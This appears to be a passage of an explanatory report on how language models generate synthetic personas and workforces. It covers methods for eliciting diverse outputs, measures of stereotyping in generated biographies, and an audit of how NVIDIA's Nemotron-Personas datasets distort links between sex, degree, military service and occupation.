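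In creative writing, asking a model for a list of responses with their probabilities increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one piece at a time. Human judges also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes averaged 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 when requested as a list and 3.01 when the list included probabilities, so the list produced nearly all the gain. Poems averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so adding probabilities mattered more. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants.

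The stated probabilities can't replace official statistics. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet name American states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Probabilities for nurses would probably reflect how often each kind of nurse appears in text, not how many of each kind hospitals employ.

Later users have had weaker results with the original prompt. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the original prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Moving the request for probabilities from the system prompt to the user's message closed some or all of the gap.

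Chen and Kumar (2026), in *Synonymix*, tried the method on personas. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write life stories for people drawn from an American survey. The facts differed from person to person, but the structure and style were remarkably similar, and several stories included a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". The same details kept appearing when the researchers then asked for low-probability life stories. They report this as an observation, without counts, but it shows why a tester should compare both the wording of biographies and the attributes in them.

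Some developers combine the request for probabilities with outside material. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on users' own devices, describes giving a model a passage of text and asking it to suggest several people who might have written it, each with a plausibility score. Each request starts from a different passage, so the variety doesn't depend on the model alone.

### Do the people have to exist?

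The main objection to all these methods is that a widely spread population can be full of kinds of people who hardly exist in real life. Attitudes and circumstances are correlated, and including every combination ignores this. Chen and Kumar, who build new personas by recombining parts of different life stories, warn that the result could be a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that making personas as different as possible from one another can leave out most ordinary people. The researchers selected small sets from a fixed pool of personas and counted how much of the pool had a close match in each set. A random set matched 59% of the pool, and a set chosen for coverage matched 90%. A set chosen to keep its members as far apart as possible matched only 0.5%, so software that works for such extreme personas may still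 fail most of its users. Extreme personas can still help a model produce varied ideas. When a model had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, personas that the researchers evolved to be unlike one another made its answers 78.8% more diverse than using no persona.

Defenders of coverage reply that a stress test is meant to find faults, not estimate frequencies. If the security tool locks out a night worker, it has a fault whether 2% or 0.2% of employees work at night. Wang, Maddi and colleagues likewise describe adding synthetic outliers when real data contain too few to test a product's robustness. Full coverage also includes hostile and bigoted people, whom models usually avoid portraying. Paglieri and colleagues consider them useful for testing, but recommend filtering the brief first-stage descriptions before using such personas in public-facing products.

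This reply is convincing as long as the personas describe people who could exist and nobody uses the test results to estimate how common a problem is. If 5 of 25 personas work at night and the tool locks out all five, the failure rate in the test is 20%. In the company where 2% of employees work at night, it would be 2%. Weighting the personas can correct the figure when the real share is known, but it often isn't known for attitudes such as trust in institutions, which official statistics rarely record.

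Frequencies also matter once the test has found a fault. Making the security tool accept more logins at odd hours would let more attackers through, and whether that is worth it depends partly on how many employees really work at night.

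## The case that generated people are stereotyped even when the proportions are right

A model can generate a workforce with the right proportions and still stereotype the people in it. Suppose the payroll firm from earlier has 12 women among its 60 developers, matching its reference distribution. The model could still write every woman a biography about breaking barriers in a male field, and write the men biographies about databases and weekend cycling. The total variation distance for sex and job would be zero, because it compares only the proportion of people in each group, not how they are described.

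Stereotyped biographies can also spoil a test for sex bias in a hiring tool, which requires applicants who differ only in sex. If the women's biographies also use different words and the tool scores them lower, the tester can't tell whether their sex or the wording caused the lower scores.

### Counting the words that set a group apart

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a way to find words that distinguish descriptions of different demographic groups. It uses the linguistic idea of markedness, that speakers tend to mention an identity only when it departs from an assumed default. The paper treats White people and men as the defaults and looks for words that are significantly more common in descriptions of other groups. A word counts as marked for Black women only if it is significantly more common in descriptions of them than in descriptions of White people and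 in descriptions of men.

The test compares a word's odds in the two sets of descriptions. It first adds the word's count in a background collection of text, so that a rare word doesn't look important by chance:

$$z = \frac{\ln\frac{c_1+p}{N_1+P-c_1-p}-\ln\frac{c_2+p}{N_2+P-c_2-p}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_1+p}+\frac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the word's counts in the texts about the group and the default, and $p$ is its count in the background text. $N_1$, $N_2$ and $P$ are the total numbers of words in those three texts. A word is marked if its score is above 1.96. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about women developers and 10,000 about men developers, and the two sets together serve as the background.

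| Word | Count for women | Count for men | Score | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resilient | 40 | 5 | 2.98 | Yes |
| work | 60 | 50 | 0.55 | No |
| trailblazer | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | No |

"Trailblazer" appears only for women, but three uses are too few for it to qualify as a marked word. With ten times as much text and the same rates, its score would be 3.10, high enough to qualify. The number of marked words therefore depends on the amount of text, and a long list from a large sample doesn't by itself show heavy stereotyping.

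Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 2,700 descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." GPT-4's marked words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black people, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" for Latina women. None of the top words was negative in tone, so a filter for insults would have missed them. Even words that seem to counter a stereotype can single a group out, as in GPT-3.5's descriptions, where "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women.

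The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess each persona's group from the text after removing pronouns and explicit references to race and gender. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4. Many of the clues concerned hair, skin and build, which employee profiles rarely mention, so its accuracy would probably be lower for a staff list. Even so, deleting someone's race or sex from a generated profile may not hide it from a hiring tool.

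### Generated personas compared with people's own answers

Frequent use of a word like "resilience" would be fair if people used it that often about themselves. To check this, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 141 people recruited in the United States six questions about themselves, their aspirations, their defining traits, their average day, their values and their skills. They dropped 15 people whose answers a detection program attributed to AI, leaving 126.

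GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing these people. The prompts had four levels of detail: race; race and age; race, age and gender; and a full profile that also gave occupation, nationality and relationship status. The 126 people, three models and four levels of detail produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

In an example from the preprint *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025), a participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects, wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and living with a severely impaired immune system. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and about often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. A real engineer could have written that, but such themes recur too regularly, as the marked words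 show. The table lists some of the top ten marked words for each group.

| Group | Generated personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | community, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, home, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, business, festival, native |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, language, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela (grandmother), salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, freedom |

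White personas had plainer words, such as "town", "hiking" and "work". The real writers' lists also include familiar associations, such as "math" and "anime" for Asian writers, but each of these groups had only 21 to 28 people, so one enthusiast could put a word on the list. Still, the models constantly made ancestry their subject, which real writers rarely did.

The generated answers were also more positive than real people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier scored Hispanic personas' answers at 0.81 and Hispanic people's at 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias, meaning praise that still stereotypes people, and describe it as strongest for minorities. Their figures only partly support that: the gap was larger for Hispanic (0.33) and Black (0.26) personas than for White ones (0.18), but it was smallest for Asian ones (0.08).

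### Four measures of how the stories differ

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also used four measures to compare the answers. Most of these rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

| Measure | What it captures | Models, race only | Models, full profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | Average distance between two texts | 1.621 | 1.713 | 1.910 |
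| Novelty | Gap between a group's average distance and that of all groups combined, doubled | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.105 |
| Surprisal | Average distance between one sentence and the next, doubled | 1.165 | 1.267 | 1.276 |
| Complexity | Rarity of the words and spread of their meanings | 1.720 | 1.717 | 0.656 |

Models given a full profile nearly matched people on surprisal, so their stories changed subject about as freely. Their vocabulary, however, was much more elaborate than people's. A high novelty score isn't necessarily good, because a group also scores high when its texts are unusually alike. The breakdown by group shows this, though it covers just the race-only prompts.

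| Group | Diversity, models | Diversity, people | Novelty, models | Novelty, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.246 | 0.051 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.334 | 0.015 |

The answers from White personas varied far more than those from Asian personas, even though the prompts were just as repetitive for both groups. This difference is the study's strongest evidence, because repetition in the prompts can't explain it. The Asian personas' answers would be expected to vary less than those of 26 different people, since the race-only prompt was identical for all 26 Asian participants.

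The sizes of these scores are uncertain, because some are higher than the published formula allows. The average distance among $n$ texts can't exceed $n/(n-1)$, which is about 1.01 for a hundred texts, and complexity can't exceed 1. The researchers must have used another scale for some of the figures. Comparisons of diversity between groups should still hold if the scale was the same throughout. The complexity comparisons are less reliable, because the models score 2.6 times as high as people in the overall results but only about twice as high in the breakdown by group.

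### Six kinds of harm

From these results, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues identify six harms of description.

| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Reducing people to common beliefs about their group | Hispanic personas keep mentioning an abuela and salsa |
| Disparagement | Treating hardship as a group's normal state, even in praise | The engineering manager's defining trait is resilience |
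| Dehumanisation | Leaving out the ordinary, untidy parts of a life | Nothing in her generated answer resembles her volunteering or her illness |
| Erasure | Removing the differences within a group | American Indian personas tell much the same story about land and elders |
| Exoticism | Turning a culture into a colourful display | "Aloha" becomes a typical word for multiracial personas |
| Quality of service | Producing worse personas for some groups | A designer gets more varied White users than Asian ones |

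These six interpretations are based on only a few measurements, so they are not separate findings. For example, erasure and quality of service are both based largely on the diversity scores.

### The people and the models had different instructions

None of the six questions mentioned race, although participants had just selected theirs on a form. The models' prompt, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues print in the preprint, included the persona's race and the instruction "Your post must reflect your persona strongly." In the race-only version, the persona had no other traits. A model that wrote about heritage was therefore roughly following the prompt, and people given the same instruction might also have written about heritage.

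An earlier experiment by Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea suggests that playing a role encourages stereotyping in people as well as models, at least to some extent. As Cheng and colleagues recount, Black and White Americans described themselves, then imagined being of the other race and described themselves again. White participants' descriptions of an imagined Black self contained the most stereotypes.

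Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same wording as the human writers, so their comparison is fairer. Both models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the humans did. The humans used a wider range of those words, while the models kept to favourable ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". Word lists are a crude test, though. GPT-3.5 used words from the list of Black stereotypes more often for White personas than for Black ones, partly because it described White men as tall and athletic.

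The full-profile prompts are a fairer test, since race is only one detail among several. They closed about a third of the gap in diversity between models and people and 40% of the gap in novelty, but the rest remained. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from studies of four models with 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities.

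The way a prompt conveys identity strongly affects how stereotyped the persona is. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Even after they removed words repeated from the prompt, the marked words included "resilience" and "heritage". The descriptions had fewer marked words when the prompt implied the group through a name such as "Ms. Garcia" or presented it as earlier answers in an interview. The most extreme case was OLMo-2-32B, which wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions mainly in a language other than English when the prompt began with wording such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", and none in the interview format.

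### Varied vocabulary is not the same as varied people

*When AI Writes Personas* (Sethi, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The study applied eleven measures of vocabulary to 450 persona descriptions by GPT-4o and found no meaningful difference by age, gender or country. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It averaged 0.72, which the researchers class as high. A description of a farmer scored 0.59 because it kept repeating "farm", and one of a student scored 0.82.

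These measures score each text separately, so a hundred copies of one richly worded biography would all score well. Sethi and colleagues didn't test race, where the other studies found the clearest problems, and they say their result doesn't show that bias is absent.

Age had a statistically significant effect on two measures, which are the same measure on two scales. The researchers call the effect extremely weak. But if they counted age in years, a 60-year-old's description would score 0.56 lower than a 20-year-old's on the first measure. That is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which would be large enough to deserve a closer look.

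### Measuring caricature

Some differences between groups are real, so a method for detecting stereotypes shouldn't flag every difference. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) therefore defines a caricature as an answer that is both recognisable and exaggerated. It measures whether answers are recognisable with an individuation score, which is how accurately a classifier can tell a persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

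The second score, exaggeration, places each answer on a scale between the topic and the identity. If $s$ is the answer's position, $s_t$ that of an unspecified person discussing the topic and $s_p$ that of the persona with no topic to discuss, then

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s-s_t}{s_p-s_t}$$

With $s_t=-0.2$, $s_p=0.4$ and $s=0.1$, the score is 0.5, halfway between discussing the topic and discussing oneself. In one example, GPT-4 was supposed to post about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but it wrote about identity instead.

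In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad topics, such as health, than for specific ones. The same may apply to synthetic companies, where a message about a failed database may be less caricatured than an "about me" page, but the study didn't test that. The measure is quick to run. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many model-driven agents, reran it on GPT-3.5 in about 20 minutes.

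A low caricature score doesn't rule out stereotypes. GPT-4's forum posts as a woman scored low, but when the prompt named no topic, one post praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier. The measure uses posts from prompts without a topic only to set the persona's end of the scale, so it doesn't check them for stereotypes.

### What the evidence covers about work

Most of these findings don't concern jobs. The prompts in *Marked Personas*, *CoMPosT* and the study by Lutz and colleagues gave no occupation, and Sethi and colleagues didn't compare occupations. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, only the full-profile personas, a quarter of the total, had one. Among these, the marked words for White personas included "clients", "business", "director" and "editor", while those for Hispanic personas included "family", "roots" and "abuela". The jobs came from the real participants,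 and 23 White people could easily have included a director and an editor, so these words are weak evidence that the models described White people by their work and Hispanic people by their background. A fair test would give every group the same jobs.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about jobs, though from short stories instead of staff profiles. Twenty-three recent models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or professional field, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Other models then extracted the attributes that the writing model had added. An association between a specified attribute and an added one counted if it was statistically significant and the added attribute was at least twice as common as usual. For example, if 10% of all characters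 worked in finance, at least 20% of Jewish characters would have to work in finance for the association to count.

A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which associations reinforce harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the panel judged harmful, many of them involving professional field, education, employment or income. All 23 models linked nonbinary people to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people to finance. Only three models gave women administrative jobs unusually often, but when the prompt gave the character an administrative job, models made the character a woman unusually often in all ten languages.

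If a program draws both sex and job from official statistics, the model chooses neither, so it can't match them by stereotype. But the model may still choose the person's schooling, finances and family background, and those choices can be stereotyped.

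## Whether matching each attribute separately gives a realistic workforce

Drawing sex and job from official statistics doesn't guarantee a realistic workforce, because the program can still combine them wrongly. Firm B in the payroll example has the right totals for both, but twice as many female developers as it should.

Published datasets can contain the same error. Meyer and Corneil call the correlations between attributes in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas datasets "statistically faithful". Bae compared the datasets with official figures for seven countries, most thoroughly for South Korea. In the Korean dataset, some pairs of attributes are linked about as strongly as in reality, but others have only about a third of their real association.

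### Measuring the link between sex and job

Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are associated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the strongest possible link). It compares the number of people in each combination, $O$, with the number $E$ that would be there if the attributes were unrelated:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

$n$ is the number of people, and $k$ is the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer (two, for sex). In the payroll firm, 40% of the staff are women and 60 people are developers, so $E$ for female developers is 24, but the reference has 12. The four combinations add up to 6 + 4 + 9 + 6 = 25, so $V=\sqrt{25/100}=0.5$.

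| | Reference | Firm C | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women developers | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Men developers | 48 | 42 | 36 |
| Women administrators | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Men administrators | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Women in the whole firm | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Developers in the whole firm | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cramér's V | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

A program could produce Firm C by averaging the developer rate for each person's sex with the overall rate. In the reference workforce, 30% of women, 80% of men and 60% of all staff are developers. Averaging gives a woman a 45% chance of being a developer and a man a 70% chance, which produces 18 female and 42 male developers. The totals still match exactly, but the gap between the rates for men and women halves from 50 percentage points to 25.

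V has no direction, so a firm with 36 female developers and 4 female administrators would also score 0.5, even though this reverses the usual pattern. A matching V is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the share of women in each job needs checking too.

### What the Korean dataset keeps and what it loses

Bae divides V in the dataset by V in the reference and flags any ratio below 0.7. This cutoff is a rule of thumb with no basis in statistical theory. Two of the six combinations are controls that Bae expected to pass. The other four concern work and military service, including links between occupation and attributes that NVIDIA describes as independent influences on it.

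| Combination | V, dataset | V, reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of degree and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Birth year, sex and first name (control) | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status (control) | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

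No suitable official table exists for military service or names, so Bae built the reference for each from known rules and rates. The ratios for these two attributes are therefore rougher than the rest.

The result for sex and occupation comes from sorting the dataset's job titles into the nine main groups of South Korea's official classification. These are the shares of women in six of those groups.

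| Occupational group | Dataset | Official, late 2025 | Dataset ÷ official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% | 3.0 |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% | 1.0 |
| Elementary workers, such as cleaners | 42.7% | 51.4% | 0.8 |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% | 0.8 |

Women are too common in the three most male groups and 8 to 12 percentage points too rare in the three most female ones (service, clerical and elementary work). This is the opposite of the exaggeration that van der Linden and colleagues found when they asked language models for workers directly. Some link between sex and occupation remains. The group sizes Bae reports imply that women make up about 44% of the dataset's workers, so every group would be about 44% female if sex and occupation were unrelated, but the actual shares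 range from 25% to 59%. The dataset therefore resembles firm C more than firm B.

Both controls passed. Old-fashioned names such as Young-ja and Soon-ja belong to 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007, much as in real life. In the marital status control, no share is off by more than 2.9 percentage points. NVIDIA probably drew names directly from a table that includes sex and birth year, which would explain why the names fit the personas' ages. Song and Hong also found a close match for the combination of sex, age and province, which NVIDIA does not say it treated as independent of each other.

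Some of the totals are wrong, however. Bae finds 7.1 points too many people with bachelor's degrees. Bae's general check of the totals also shows 9.3 points too few unmarried people, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller gaps in the marital status control. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Degrees that barely affect careers

The link between field of study and occupation is the weakest. Bae compared the dataset's graduates with a government survey of 11,823 people who had recently finished four-year degrees.

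| Field of degree and type of job | Dataset | Graduate survey |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, in plant and machine work | 3.8% | 18.1% |
| Engineering, in professional jobs | 29.7% | 53.1% |
| Engineering, in clerical jobs | 44.3% | 19.1% |
| Information technology, in professional jobs | 25.9% | 65.3% |
| Education, in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Arts and humanities, in plant and machine work | 2.8% | 3.3% |

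In the survey, engineering graduates are 14.8 percentage points more likely than arts graduates to do plant and machine work, but in the dataset the difference is 1 point. Someone who filtered the dataset for engineering graduates to staff an invented factory would get mostly office workers, and filtering for plant operators would turn up few people with engineering degrees.

The survey isn't an ideal reference because it dates from 2018 and covers people 18 to 20 months after graduation, while the personas are aged 19 to 99. Careers change with age, so some difference is expected. But when Bae kept only university graduates aged 23 to 26, the gap for engineers in plant work barely changed, from 14.3 to 14.5 points. Several other gaps are around 40 points, which is too much to blame on the survey being eight years old.

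### A country with almost no conscripts

South Korea drafts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of those aged 19 to 22 are serving at any time. In the dataset, 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty. Even if no man aged 23 to 25 served, the real rate for men aged 19 to 25 would be about 15%. The dataset's rate peaks at 1.7% among men aged 31 to 35, who have normally finished their service.

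These figures look like those of career soldiers, who make up 0.7% to 1.0% of men before retirement age by Bae's estimate. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which documents an extended version of the Korean edition, also puts soldiers at about 1% of everyone in work. The generator may have treated the army as an ordinary employer and left out conscription.

This matters for an invented company because military service delays careers. In the dataset, 61% of men aged 19 to 29 are in the labour force, compared with 45% in official figures. Bae attributes part of the mismatch among young people to definitions, because the audit counts job-seekers as outside the labour force while the official figures include them. For young men, though, counting job-seekers would raise the dataset's rate and widen the gap.

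The labour force comparison also shows how V can mislead. Its ratio of 1.09 passes comfortably, even though the participation rate is 16 points too high for young men and about 13 points too low for people over 60.

### How job titles affect the verdict

The result for sex and occupation depends on how an auditor sorts the dataset's 2,120 different job titles into the nine groups. Bae first used text-matching rules, but they sorted only 25 of 35 official category names correctly, so Bae also reviewed 757 titles by hand and had three language models classify them. With the hand-assigned codes, the ratio of the two V values rises from 0.578 to between 0.713 and 0.725, just above the threshold of 0.7.

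The higher figures are probably closer to the truth. The three language models agreed with one another (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 to 0.93) far more than with the rules (0.52 to 0.56). But they aren't fully independent of Bae's codes, because Bae could see suggested answers while reviewing the titles.

Coding errors also tend to make the associations in a dataset look weaker than they are. If an auditor miscodes some plant operators as clerks and some clerks as plant operators, the shares of women in the two groups become more alike. Bae tested the rules by adding random errors to as many as 20% of the codes, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 every time. One would expect this result whether or not the original verdict was right, because random errors normally weaken an association.

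Some disagreements come from changes between editions of the occupational classification. The current edition lists apartment and building guards (28,754 records) as elementary workers, while the previous one listed them as service workers. If NVIDIA used the older edition, part of the apparent error is due only to this reclassification.

The hand-assigned codes move the dataset across an arbitrary threshold but barely change its main gaps, the excess of women among plant operators and managers. Women are 29.3% of plant operators under the rules and 29.2% under the hand-assigned codes, about three times the official share. For managers, the figures are 39.5% and 38.5%, about twice the official share.

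Bae also checked whether errors like these affect predictions by training a simple statistical model on the dataset to predict a person's occupational group from sex, age and education. For other personas from the same dataset, the predicted mix of jobs almost exactly matched the actual mix (a total variation distance of 0.001). For 816 employed people from a real Korean survey, the distance was 0.159.

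### The disclosed assumption doesn't explain the errors

Builders have to simplify somewhere. A table covering sex, six age groups, 17 provinces and 2,120 job titles would have more than 432,000 cells even before it included education, and no official source publishes one. Bae links the lost associations to the independent influences that NVIDIA assumes for occupation in the Korean edition, but that assumption is weaker than it sounds. A common way to write it for two of the influences, sex and field of study, is

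$$P(\text{job}\mid\text{sex, field})\;\propto\; a(\text{job})\times b(\text{job, sex})\times c(\text{job, field})$$

The factor $b$ can make men ten times as likely as women to operate machinery, and $c$ can make engineers far more likely than arts graduates to do so. The formula rules out only combined effects of sex and degree. A program that followed it with the right factors could still reproduce the links between sex and occupation and between degree and occupation. Something else must have weakened those links, such as the kind of averaging that produced firm C.

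The assumptions in other editions point the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), occupation in the American dataset is independent of zip code once education, age and sex are fixed:

$$P(\text{job}\mid\text{sex, age, education, zip code})=P(\text{job}\mid\text{sex, age, education})$$

This assumption still lets a person's job depend on their sex, so it gives no reason to expect the wrong share of women in any job nationally. Yet Bae found a larger error in the share of women for the United States than for South Korea. About 4% of American construction labourers are women, but in the dataset about 50% are, which is roughly the share expected if jobs had been assigned without regard to sex.

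The editions for three Asian countries make stronger assumptions about education. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (ja_JP)* treats occupation as independent of education once prefecture and sex are fixed. Under this assumption, a surgeon in Tokyo is no more likely to have a degree than a cleaner of the same sex in the city. The Indian and Singaporean editions, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)* and *Nemotron Personas (en_SG)* (2026), assume that a person's degree has no bearing on occupation once district, age and sex are fixed. Bae tested only sex and occupation outside South Korea, so nobody has measured how much these assumptions reduce realism. For an invented company, they may matter more than errors in the share of women, because a reader of staff profiles will notice a surgeon who left school at 15.

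### Seven countries compared

To compare countries, Bae divided the share of women in each group by the official share and counted the groups where the ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.25.

| Country | Official figures | Groups outside the range | Most extreme group, error in the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2025 | 4 of 9 | Plant and machine operators, +19.6 points |
| United States | 2024 | 5 of 10 | Construction labourers, +46.5 |
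| Japan | 2024 | 2 of 7 | Agriculture and forestry, +14.6 |
| India | 2023–24 | 4 of 8 | Service and sales workers, +44.1 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 1 of 6 | Construction and craft workers, +6.2 |
| Singapore | 2024 | 4 of 7 | Service and sales workers, −29.3 |
| France | 2025 | 0 of 6 | Artisans, −5.9 |

The pattern in the United States is similar to South Korea's, with 18.5 points too many women among software developers in the dataset and 26 points too few among customer service representatives. India may have a different problem. Unless women's real share of service and sales workers there is below 6%, adding 44.1 points makes them the majority, which reverses the imbalance instead of reducing it.

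Bae warns against ranking the countries by these counts, even though the French dataset looks best and the American one worst. Broad groups hide errors. If an auditor combined the payroll firm's developers and administrators into one group called office staff, 40% of that group at Firm B would be women, exactly as in the reference, and Firm B would pass. The French dataset has only eight occupation labels, which Bae sorted into six groups. When Bae used six similarly broad groups for South Korea, the count fell from four of nine to two of six, and the largest error fell from about 20 points to 13.8. Some Korean errors remained, so broad groups may not fully explain the French result.

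For the Japanese edition, Bae had to compare men and women by industry rather than occupation, because the job labels give only an industry, firm size and career stage. Women can be well represented in the construction industry while almost none of them are bricklayers, because construction companies also employ clerks.

The choice of official source also affects the result. In four of the five countries where Bae could switch from labour surveys to the censuses that NVIDIA cites, the count changed by at most one. In India, it rose from four groups to seven. Bae connects this rise with the age of the census, which dates from 2011, but NVIDIA based the Indian dataset on that same census, so the dataset should fit it better than a recent survey. A more likely cause is a later step, in which NVIDIA used a language model to help estimate how people in the census's 26 broad occupations divide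 among roughly 3,000 detailed ones.

NVIDIA has since expanded the collection. Its *Person Sampling* also lists the United Kingdom, Germany, El Salvador and Vietnam, which Bae's audit does not cover.

Collections that don't use official statistics may have even weaker links between sex and job. Bae searched a million records from Persona Hub, the collection drawn from web data, for people whose sex and job were both clear from the text, and found 1,591 in four occupations. V was 0.208, compared with 0.594 in American statistics, a ratio of 0.35. The share of women was about one and a half times the real figure among software developers and about a fifth lower than the real figure among teachers. This is only a hint, because there were so few usable records and there is no way of knowing whether they are typical.

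### An error or a choice

A dataset with more female machinists and more male clerks than the real world might reflect a mistake or an attempt to avoid stereotypes. Bae acknowledges that the numbers for sex and occupation look the same either way, and suggests three possible causes: a deliberate decision by NVIDIA, the language model's tendency towards the middle, and default settings in the sampling software.

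There is some evidence that NVIDIA deliberately evened out the sexes within jobs. It took special care in the Singaporean edition to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about ethnicity and religion, and it instructs the language model to avoid stereotypes when writing biographies. But neither statement is about the share of women in each job. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* (2026) instead says that every persona matches real occupational distributions, so if the company did even out the sexes on purpose, it didn't tell its users.

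The other Korean failures are better evidence of a mistake, because avoiding gender stereotypes would not require moving engineering graduates into clerical jobs or removing conscripts from the army. Several links to occupation weakened together, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how the program assigns jobs. The language model is a less likely cause in South Korea because, according to Meyer and Corneil, the occupation is chosen before the model receives it. Bae notes that NVIDIA could resolve the question by publishing the structure of its statistical model and the sampler's settings.

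A flattened workforce can suit a hiring test that needs enough women in every job. For other tests, flattening hides the problem the tester is looking for. Suppose the payroll firm buys software that recommends bonuses for half the developers and a tenth of the administrators, without looking at anyone's sex.

| | Women recommended | Men recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Reference workforce | 22% | 42% |
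| Firm C | 28% | 38% |
| Firm B | 34% | 34% |

In the reference workforce, men are almost twice as likely as women to get a bonus because most developers are men. In firm B, the difference disappears, so a tester would conclude that the software treats men and women alike. All three firms have 40 women and 60 developers, so checking these totals would not reveal the problem.

A user who needs the real pattern can restore part of it with cell weights. Among Korean plant and machine operators, each woman would count as about 0.33 of a person (9.7 ÷ 29.3) and each man as about 1.28 (90.3 ÷ 70.7). This would correct the share of women in the group, but the engineers would still be in the wrong jobs. Correcting that would require official figures broken down jointly by sex, degree and occupation.

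## Where the repeated names and skewed demographics come from

Reweighting the personas can correct the share of women in a generated workforce, but it doesn't explain why the model got the share wrong. The cause affects whether a new model, prompt or setting will fix the problem. It could be the model's training text, the later tuning that makes it an assistant, or the way a program samples its answers.

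Language models are trained in stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. Preference tuning, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that people like or that a program can verify. Companies rarely release the model from each stage, so the best evidence on what causes repeated names and skewed demographics comes from OLMo. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, publishes its intermediate models and training data.

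### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Repetition is easiest to see in names because they are easy to count. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave nine versions of Claude 30 different prompts for one fictional expert, such as a neuroscientist for a short story, and another 30 for two people, such as two co-authors of a paper. The table shows how many responses out of 30 contained each name, calculated from the published percentages.

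| Claude version, by release date | Elena Vasquez, one expert | Elena Vasquez, pair | Marcus Chen, pair | Both names, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
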